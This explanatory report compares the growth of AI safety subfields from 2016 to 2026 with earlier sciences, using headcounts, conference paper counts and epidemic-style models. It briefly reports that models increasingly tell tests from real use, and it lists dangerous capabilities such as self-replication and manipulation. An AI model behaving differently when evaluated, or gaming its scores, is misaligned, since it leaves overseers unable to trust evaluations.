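# How quickly AI safety subfields have matured, 2016 to 2026

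## What it means for a research field to mature

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. It began as a worry among philosophers and a few computer scientists. Today it has its own workshops, software tools and specialist teams inside AI companies, and a few governments have started to make some of its practices legally required (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

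Whether AI safety has grown faster than earlier sciences matters because AI systems improve quickly, and a research field that develops at an ordinary pace could still be late. The question is hard to answer for AI safety as a whole. A team that studies the inner workings of neural networks and a team that tests whether a chatbot can help with a cyberattack share a motive but little else, and their areas of research could easily mature at different speeds. It is therefore better to assess each subfield separately. A subfield is a research area within AI safety that has its own problem, methods and recognisable community.

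### The three main subfields

All three concern large AI models like those behind ChatGPT. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers. Training gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows, and its developers mostly cannot say what those rules are. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

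Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares one main approach with reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. The researcher splits the network into simpler parts, guesses what each part does and then tests the guess. Splitting the network is hard because the obvious parts, the individual artificial neurons, often each respond to several unrelated things. When the approach works, the results can be surprising. For example, researchers who took apart a small network that had learned clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) found that it added numbers using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves.

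Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. It starts from the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. It then collects people's preferences between answers and uses them to train a reward model to predict which answers people will like. Finally, it adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible, though RLHF is now one part of a longer training process.

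RLHF needs judges who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use medical advice as an example of a case where the judges can't. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken material. The question is whether people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a person judges the outcome. The hope is that judging an argument is much easier than producing the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats debate as a primary approach to the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) opens with a definition in which the overseer has substantially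 fewer resources than the system under review.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine such capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping someone acquire weapons, manipulating people, and spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control. The paper distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Many developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties the results of such tests to safeguards or limits.

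### Growth and maturation

A research field matures when its members agree on what the problems are, can use one another's methods, and get results that still hold some years later. Growth in the number of researchers and papers often accompanies maturation, but either can happen without the other, and there is some quantitative evidence on how this happens.

*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) mapped co-authorship in nine fields, from cosmic strings to nanotechnology. Each field began as scattered clusters of collaborators, which later joined into one network where chains of co-authors connected nearly everybody. Bettencourt and Kaiser take this merger as a sign that a field has formed, reasoning that people can collaborate so widely only once they share questions, concepts and methods.

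The mathematics behind this is short. If N is the number of authors and E the number of co-author links, the fields follow

E = c × N^α

where c and α are constants that differ from field to field. The average author then has 2E/N links, which is 2c × N^(α−1). For nanotechnology α is 1.36, so each doubling of the number of authors gives the average author about 28% more collaborators. If α is 1, the average stays flat however many people arrive: the field gets bigger without knitting together. In their earlier work Bettencourt and Kaiser had found one field like that, cold fusion, which grew up around a 1989 claim that other laboratories could not reproduce.

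The giant network also formed at 114 authors for the theory of cosmic inflation, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science, so there is no set number of authors at which a topic becomes a field. Bettencourt and Kaiser point out that yearly counts of authors or papers would not show this change. Of the 50 research topics in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018), only 22 grew into densely connected communities, and 9 showed little or no sign of cohering.

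The same test is not enough on its own for AI safety, because co-authorship is only a loose proxy for shared methods, especially in company research. The paper by Bowman and colleagues has 47 authors, most of them at Anthropic. It creates 1,081 pairs of co-authors, but few of those pairs are evidence of agreement between independent groups.

A more direct sign of maturity would be a stable set of problems, but the topics of safety papers appear to have shifted a lot since 2020. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% by 2025. The combined share of threat modelling, capability control, defence and robustness rose from 18% to 60% over the same years. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares are weak evidence, since 55.9% and 17.6% are what 19 and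 6 papers out of 34 would give, and by the paper's own account shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers. An obvious cause of the shift is the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers something new to attack and defend. Still, a field whose attention shifts this much in five years has not yet settled on its main problems.

The maturity of AI safety also depends on the maturity of AI science as a whole. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern AI's abilities have outrun scientific understanding of it, and that a well-developed science of AI would predict and explain far more than the present one does. If that is right, subfields such as mechanistic interpretability are held back partly by a gap in machine learning generally, and more safety researchers alone won't close it.

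### Four indicators

Nobody can measure maturity directly, so comparisons between fields rely on proxies. Four are available for most of AI safety: headcount, publications, shared methods, and adoption by developers. Shared methods and adoption are better indicators of maturity but harder to count than headcount and publications, which mainly track growth.

Headcount shows how much effort a field can call on. It is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their week on the field count as one. The measure is weakest where it depends on deciding who belongs to the field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strict technical meaning covers only work that traces causes inside a network, while a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. Some people use the term for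 whatever comes out of one community with roots in AI safety, and others use it for all research on interpreting AI models. Language researchers started a popular workshop on the inner workings of neural networks in 2018, two years before the term existed. Many of them would be included in a count based on technique, but most would be left out of one based on community. The choice of definition can therefore change the subfield's headcount by a large amount.

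Growth in headcount, or in anything else, is easiest to compare as a doubling time: the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a fraction r each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + r)^T. Setting that equal to 2 gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A workforce that grows by 21% a year doubles in about 3.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.21) and becomes 6.7 times as large over a decade. Whether that is fast depends on how quickly other fields are growing. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, found that the numbers of papers and authors on the preprint server arXiv both doubled every six years, or grew by about 12% a year. Some of that growth presumably came from more scientists choosing to post there. Even so, a subfield that doubles its arXiv papers in six years has only kept pace with arXiv as a whole.

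Publications show what a field produces and what its researchers focus on, but the picture depends on which publications are counted. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gathered 2,666 papers from two databases and another 117 by following references from influential work, then read through them and kept 383. They excluded most preprints and all discussion on online forums, where much AI safety work first appears.

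The larger problem with counting papers, even accurately, is that their number can grow without progress. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, puts the increase in papers at about 16-fold over fifty years in most disciplines. It also describes an analysis of 90 million papers by Chu and Evans, who found that as a field's output rises, new papers have a harder time getting noticed and established ideas become harder to challenge. *Pandora's Box* (2023) summarises a separate survey of 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, which also found that innovation had not kept pace with output. Both accounts are second-hand, and the fields studied are mostly far larger than AI safety. In a young subfield, each additional paper may well still help, but a count of papers can't show whether it does.

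Shared methods are the tools, datasets and tests that separate groups have in common. They let one team check another's result or build on it without starting over, but they don't guarantee that the method works. Before 2020, the standard way to interpret an image-recognition network was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how doubts about these maps grew while they were still the dominant tool. Similar problems arose with probes, which are small classifiers that try to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal state. Without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. A tool can spread because it is easy to run and makes attractive pictures. Mechanistic interpretability has limited protection against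 this because, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the subfield has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful.

Uptake means that a frontier developer uses the method on its own models. This is in some ways the most demanding indicator, since the developer must commit staff and computing power to the work while also trying to ship a product. RLHF easily meets this standard. But a developer can also adopt a method for show. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and they note that most such risk management is voluntary. Publishing a policy is much easier than delaying a product because of it. Shevlane and colleagues addressed a related danger in 2023, when they urged developers who get a worrying test result to fix the underlying issue and not merely change how the model scores. Bengio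 and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may run an evaluation in good faith and learn less from it than it thinks.

### Why the comparison starts in 2016

In June 2016 six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that discussion of AI accidents relied too heavily on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, which led to imprecise speculation. They wrote for people who build machine-learning systems, used an office-cleaning robot as their running example, and picked problems that were "ready for experimentation today". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the paper as turning the concerns of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky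 into a technical agenda. The list gave machine-learning researchers a common reference and established scalable oversight as a named research problem, though the problems on it fared very differently afterwards. Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still called it a commonly cited taxonomy.

The start date is nonetheless a convention. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were already reviewing a sizeable literature on robustness and safe exploration. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find that safety publications rose from 2016 onwards, but suspect that the spread of deep learning accounts for part of the rise. They see AI safety as an extension of much older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. Some subfields, however, started later. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" only in 2020, and in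 2023 Shevlane and colleagues were still describing evaluations for extreme risks as a new class of test.

Any claim about how quickly a subfield has developed depends on the choice of starting year. If a subfield grew from 10 people to 100 over ten years, it grew by 26% a year and doubled every three years. If it really began five years ago, the same increase means it grew by 58% a year and doubled every eighteen months. When older sciences began is just as debatable.

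## How fast earlier scientific fields grew

Science as a whole grows slowly. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large publication databases and estimated that the literature has grown 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. Estimates vary with the method. *Quantum technology 2.0* (2021) gives a doubling time of 12 to 13 years for Web of Science, one of those four databases, and cites an earlier estimate of nearly 24 years. A new field can easily double in less than 12 years, since a field with ten papers a year needs only ten more, so it is fairer to compare new fields with other fields when they were young.

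### A model borrowed from epidemics

One detailed attempt to measure the growth of young fields uses mathematics from epidemiology. It grew out of research on Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations in particle physics. The historian David Kaiser had traced, person by person, how the diagrams spread after 1949. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) fitted epidemic models to his record in *The power of a good idea*. In the early years, nearly everyone who learned the diagrams did so from someone who already used them, and learning them took time.

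Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, applied a version of the model to six fields. It sorts researchers into four groups:

- Susceptible (S): people who could take up the topic but haven't yet come across it.
- Exposed (E): people who are learning the topic but haven't published on it.
- Infected (I): people who publish on the topic and can pass it on.
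- Recovered (R): people who have stopped publishing on it.

N is the total of all four groups. Leaving out one minor term, the numbers change over time as follows:

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Newcomers such as graduate students join the susceptible group at a rate Λ, though for three of the fields a fixed number of newcomers a year fitted better. Each publishing researcher makes β effective contacts a year, and a fraction S/N of these are with susceptible people. An exposed researcher starts publishing on the topic after an average of 1/κ years and continues for an average of 1/γ years. The omitted term lets repeated contact shorten the time before publishing, but most of the fits did not need it.

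The reproductive number, R0 = β/γ, is the contacts per year multiplied by the years of publishing. It is the average number of people one researcher brings into the field while nearly everyone else is still susceptible. If R0 is below 1, the topic dies out unless newcomers arrive some other way.

R0 does not measure speed, though, because it leaves out how long each recruit takes to train. Early on, S/N is close to 1, and the number of publishing researchers grows at the continuous rate r that solves

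(r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ

with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. For research on H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, the fitted values are β = 1.47, κ = 0.71 and γ = 0.6, which give a doubling time of 1.9 years. Now suppose that H5N1 researchers had needed 4.5 years of training instead of 1.4. R0 would stay at 2.4, but the doubling time would rise to 3.6 years. In this model, a field that trains people three times as slowly takes about twice as long to double.

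### What the six fits show

The fitted values for the six fields vary a great deal. The last column gives an exponent that relates papers to authors, explained below.

| Field | Apprenticeship, years (1/κ) | Years of publishing (1/γ) | R0 | Papers-to-authors exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
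| H5N1 influenza | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 (1.00 before the mid-1990s) |

The apprenticeship times are the most believable numbers here. They range from 1.4 to 5 years, roughly the length of a postdoctoral post or a doctorate. Apart from H5N1, the two shortest times were in the technology fields, where many newcomers presumably already had useful skills.

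R0 is much less reliable. Inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded exponentially, has by far the highest value, 64, yet its number of authors rose in almost a straight line for more than twenty years. Bettencourt and colleagues explain that this fit depends mostly on a pool of potential researchers growing by 7% a year, and only weakly on the contact rate. We can therefore infer very little from inflation's R0 about how contagious the idea was. The publishing times also look odd, since it is hard to believe that the typical cosmic-strings researcher moved on after seven months.

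One problem is that the model has nine adjustable numbers, five rates and four starting populations, and many combinations of them can produce a similar smooth curve. In *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2009) ran into this problem when they modelled how research on kinesin, a protein that moves along tracks inside cells, spread between disciplines instead of between people. The best-fitting incubation period was 4 years by one measure and 15.5 by another, on data covering only 22 years. A good fit shows that contagion could have produced the growth, but other processes might have produced it too.

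The relation between papers and authors is simpler. In all six fields, the number of new papers in a year followed

new papers = C × (new authors)^a

where C and a are constants for each field. With quantum computing's later exponent of 1.37, doubling the number of new authors multiplies new papers by about 2.6. With the prion exponent of 0.78, it multiplies them by only 1.7. Bettencourt and colleagues read an exponent below 1 as a typical sign of a dying subject. Their own data make this doubtful, since H5N1 research had an exponent of 0.87 and was expanding fast with no sign of saturation. Biomedical papers may simply need more people each as projects grow.

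The exponent matters when comparing fields because papers and people can double at different rates. If the number of new authors in a field with an exponent of 1.37 doubles every five years, its annual output of papers doubles every 3.6 years. Comparing that field's papers with another field's headcount would make the first field seem to grow faster than it does.

### Quantum computing and carbon nanotubes

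Quantum computing grew slowly at first. The first references to it date from the late 1960s and 1970s. Richard Feynman described how quantum systems could compute in 1982, and David Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer in 1985. According to *Quantum technology 2.0*, all of quantum technology produced no more than a dozen papers in any year before 1990.

Quantum computing took off in the mid-1990s. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, and laboratory demonstrations followed within a few years. *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research* (2022) shows almost no papers before 1994 and a steady rise afterwards. This growth began 27 years after the earliest papers in Bettencourt and Kaiser's database, from 1967, and 12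 years after Feynman's work in 1982.

The epidemic model could not have predicted this take-off, because it was fitted to past recruitment and could not account for a new result that would revive interest in a quiet field. To fit the data, Bettencourt and colleagues had to manually set the supply of newcomers to start in 1990, and they acknowledge that other versions of the model might have worked too. They also forecast that the field would begin to saturate within five to ten years. In the *Bibliometric analysis*, the number of papers a year was roughly flat from 2004 to 2013, then climbed quickly after experiments by John Martinis's group.

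Research on carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, started much more quickly. Other scientists had described nanotubes before, but research began in earnest in 1991, when Sumio Iijima of the Japanese company NEC found a new way to make them. Bettencourt and colleagues' fit starts with about 500 people in the exposed group, compared with none for quantum computing. They identify these people as scientists who already worked on similar forms of carbon, such as fullerenes, which are cage-shaped molecules, and were more or less ready to contribute. Kademani, Girap and Bhanumurthy (2014), in *Scientometric investigation of global carbon nanotubes research*, counted 64,376 nanotube papers from 1992 to 2012, including 10,375 in 2012, the busiest year.

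Feynman diagrams spread unevenly for similar reasons. Bettencourt and colleagues (2005) report that Japanese physicists adopted them especially fast, having already developed related methods, while Cold War isolation and resistance from their institutions slowed Soviet physicists. Because the idea was the same in both countries, the difference must come from the people and institutions.

Quantum computing took much longer than nanotube research to become a connected field, but the two fields were nearly the same size when they did. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that the co-authorship network joined up at 171 authors in quantum computing and 157 in nanotube research.

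### The rise and fall of fields on arXiv

Epidemic models work best while a field is expanding, according to *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012). Singh and colleagues used 1.45 million arXiv papers posted up to 2018 to study the whole life of a field. Because arXiv doubles every six years, they tracked each field's share of the year's papers instead of its paper count.

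Of the 175 fields on arXiv, 72 met their conditions: at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and a peak at least three years from either end of the data. In 66 of the 72, the share rose and fell along a Gumbel curve, a lopsided hump with the formula

share(t) = (1/w) × exp(−z − e^(−z)), where z = (t − p)/w

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, p is the time of the peak and w sets the width of the hump. The formula is scaled so that the shares over a field's whole life add up to 1. When time is measured from the peak in units of w, the fields all lie close to one curve. About 37% of the area under that curve comes before the peak and 63% after, so fields fade more slowly than they rise.

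A field can keep growing while its share of arXiv falls: arXiv grows by 12% a year, so a field whose share drops by 5% a year still publishes about 6% more papers each year. The entry conditions exclude any field that was still rising in 2018, so the common curve cannot show that every field must peak. The curve is still a rough guide to a field's stage. Papers from the earliest stage averaged two authors, compared with 4.5 in late decline, and the most heavily cited papers tended to appear before the peak.

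### Fields that funders tried to build

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examines fields that philanthropists had tried to grow. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted lessons for the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. His most thorough case is bioethics.

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. New techniques such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, then raised questions that the profession mostly did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. The Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students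 within three years. Muehlhauser puts the total funding at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. This paid for research posts, workshops, visiting scholars and a journal, among other things.

In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. In 1983, 4.3% of the hospitals in a national survey had one. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and two years later the figure was 60%. That jump may overstate the change, since many of the new committees had no clear task beyond thinking about ethics.

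Philanthropy only partly explains the growth of American bioethics. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so courts and legislators had nobody but bioethicists to ask. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority and bioethicists remained marginal. Muehlhauser thinks the American field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but also that the funders were lucky.

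His other cases suggest that a field's budget is a poor guide to how fast it grows. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million to expand American geriatrics, a specialty that already had journals and professional societies. That was many times the sum that launched bioethics. Law and economics, the use of economic analysis to study legal rules, started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s but entered the academic mainstream only in the 1980s.

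Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology hardly grew. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, but they preserved only about 250 people in the roughly fifty years after the practice began in the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Its advocates have promoted it since the mid-1980s, but the US government's nanotechnology programme largely passed it over for more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. In both cases, Muehlhauser found that advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of the scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then worked to keep the advocates out. According to a cryonicist, cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, changed their society's rules to exclude cryonicists.

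The doubtful feasibility of both ideas may have mattered more than bad manners, and Muehlhauser allows that it could be the whole explanation. Carbon nanotubes give this explanation some support. They were also a new part of nanotechnology and came with bold promises, but laboratories could make and measure them.

### The yardsticks

The table below omits R0 because it is a poor guide to speed. The figure for quantum computing comes from *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022), which fitted an exponential curve to the number of papers published each year. The curve has a time constant of 5.3 years, equivalent to a doubling time of 3.7 years. This figure averages over the field's slow start and its flat decade.

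| What changed | Pace | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific publications | Doubled every 17.3 years (4.1% a year) | Bornmann and colleagues |
| US physics graduate students, late 1940s to late 1960s | Doubled every 6.2 years (12% a year) | Bettencourt and colleagues (2005) |
| arXiv papers and authors, to 2018 | Doubled every 6 years (12% a year) | Singh and colleagues |
| Quantum technology papers, latest period to 2018 | Doubled about every 5 to 6 years (12–15% a year) | *Quantum technology 2.0* |
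| Quantum computing papers, 1980–2021 | Doubled every 3.7 years (21% a year) | *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* |
| Time to train a new researcher, six fields | 1.4 to 5 years | Bettencourt and colleagues (2008) |
| US medical schools requiring an ethics course | From 0% to 84% in 12 years | Muehlhauser |

These benchmarks come from a small sample that leans towards success. All six modelled fields attracted a lasting community. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) compares eight fields and includes only one, cold fusion, as an example of science gone wrong. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled early AI safety and had good written histories, and he warns that he looked only quickly at every field except bioethics. The counts also depend heavily on how researchers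 search for papers. Bettencourt and Kaiser list 13,500 nanotube papers for 1992 to 2011, about a quarter as many as Kademani and colleagues found for the same years. Differences of a year or two in doubling time therefore mean little, but a field that doubles every two years over a long period would stand out on any of these measures. A newer method also finds a similar process in machine learning. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida, 2026) measures how sharply the literature that a field cites divides into separate clusters. The divisions weakened as superstring theory, higher-order network science and graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, took shape or changed direction. In graph representation learning they began to sharpen again from 2022, perhaps because the area had grown large enough to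 split into specialties.

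## How many people and papers AI safety has

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety that year, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese got these numbers by searching for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visiting their websites. Each estimate is an informed guess based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent output. The table lists 50 technical FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The first version added up to 620 people at 68 active organisations, and a corrected version has 604 at 67.

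This count covers the staff of AI safety organisations, so it misses some people who do AI safety research, such as academics who don't use the label or whose groups aren't known for it. The counts for some listed groups also look too low. The table gives 10 technical staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member of the group put the number at about 18. McAleese agrees that the count leaves out people who split their time between safety and other AI research, and that they could add a lot to the total.

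The non-technical figure is less certain because it is harder to decide who counts. The 2025 list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. In 2022, one reader argued that there were about 55 non-technical researchers, not 93. The fivefold rise in three years may therefore be due as much to wider definitions as to hiring.

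Public figures for 2026 are even rougher. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. The number of people in training is a better sign of growth. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, at least three times the number of technical staff counted a year earlier. Unless the field hires much faster than before, most of them will have to work elsewhere.

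### Why staff growth is probably faster than 21% a year

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical headcount from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year, or a doubling every 3.6 years. This is probably too low, because the model inflates the early headcounts by giving every organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year DeepMind started. Adding up the table under this rule gives 50 people in 2010, 56 in 2015 and 108 in 2016. The jump in 2016 comes from five new entries, including OpenAI with all 15 of its 2025 safety staff.

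One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, and McAleese accepted that the model's figure was too high. If we start from 30 and end at 604 ten years later, the annual growth rate is

(604 / 30)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.35

or 35%, and the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.35 ≈ 2.3 years.

One person's memory is weak evidence, but another method gives a similar answer. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from its founding to its size at the time. Applying this to the 2025 table, with each organisation starting at one person, gives a total of about 25 people for 2015. That implies growth of about 37% a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. Linear growth is also unrealistic, but it is surely closer to what happened than no growth.

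Comparing the two headcounts directly, 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, gives growth of 26% a year and a doubling time of three years. But the 2022 figure included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, and the 2025 table has few entries of that kind. Leaving all 80 out of the 2022 figure gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.1 years. Some of the 80 were in university groups or training programmes that the 2025 table does cover, so the right growth rate is somewhere between 26% and 40%.

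McAleese's revised estimate for 2016 is another reason to suspect an undercount. It rose from below 50 in the 2022 analysis to above 100 in the 2025 one. Most of the increase presumably comes from the change of model, but the newer list also includes more organisations. A reader suggested that if each update keeps finding groups that had already existed for years, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the latest total. That would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people.

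A doubling time of two to three years therefore seems a fair estimate, with 2.3 years as the best single figure for the decade.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, which makes it fairly easy to count. One dataset covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at three of the leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract. Papers counted as AI safety if they were about misalignment or the risks of frontier models. Papers on fairness, factual accuracy and the reliability of ordinary models went into other categories.

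| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers doubled every 0.94 years. The total number of papers accepted at the conferences doubled every 2.75 years, so some of the rise would have happened even if safety had not become more popular. Safety's share of accepted papers, which adjusts for the conferences' growth, doubled every 1.4 years.

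The growth was also very uneven, so "doubling every year" is an average of a fairly slow period and a much faster one. Between 2020 and 2022, safety papers rose from 26 to 48, a doubling time of 2.3 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next three years safety papers rose from 48 to 744, doubling about every nine months.

*Whose Safety?* reports a similar rise across ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics: 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The number of papers again took a little under a year to double, on average, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both counts include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to read titles and abstracts. If those models tend to label unrelated papers as safety papers,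 both counts will be too high.

*Whose Safety?* tested for this by running a second model, from Google's Gemma family, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as a candidate for safety or ethics, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or just a side note. Most papers pass this second test, so the models could often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second test cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, so the total could easily be off by a few hundred, though the lists before and after this cut grew in much the same way.

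The count also depends on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* selected papers using keywords and then a language model, and counted robustness and explainability as safety. It covered the same six years and found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, even though it lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML.

### How the papers divide between subfields

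Both counts sort safety papers into subfields. These include alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and control (ways to limit the damage from a model that might be working against its developers).

| Subfield | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (*Whose Safety?*) |
|---|---|---|
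| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
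| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers, including other subfields | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability is the largest subfield in both columns, and scalable oversight is much smaller. The interpretability row covers more than mechanistic interpretability, since it can include any study of how a language model works internally.

Below the top few rows, the numbers depend heavily on how each classifier separated the categories. Dangerous-capability evaluation has 55 papers in one column and 11 in the other, although the second covers more conferences. This may be partly because *Whose Safety?* has a separate category for tests of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers. An abstract that describes "a benchmark for harmful requests" could fit either category, and the classifier had no access to the rest of the paper.

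The two datasets also differ on which safety topic was largest in 2020. At the three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In the ten-conference data, work on understanding models was already more than half of the total in 2020. The datasets contain only 26 and 34 safety papers from that year, so classifying a dozen borderline papers differently could produce the whole difference. *Whose Safety?* also does not count robustness research on single-purpose models as safety, which would shrink that topic most in the years before chatbots.

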